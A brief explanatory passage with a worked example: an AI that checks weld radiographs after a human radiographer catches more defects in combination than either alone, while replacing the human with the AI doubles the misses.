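An AI does not always have to outperform a human expert to improve safety. Suppose a radiographer finds 90% of weld defects and an AI finds 80%. If the AI checks every film after the radiographer and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 2%. Replacing the radiographer with the AI would instead double the missed defects, from 10% to 20%.
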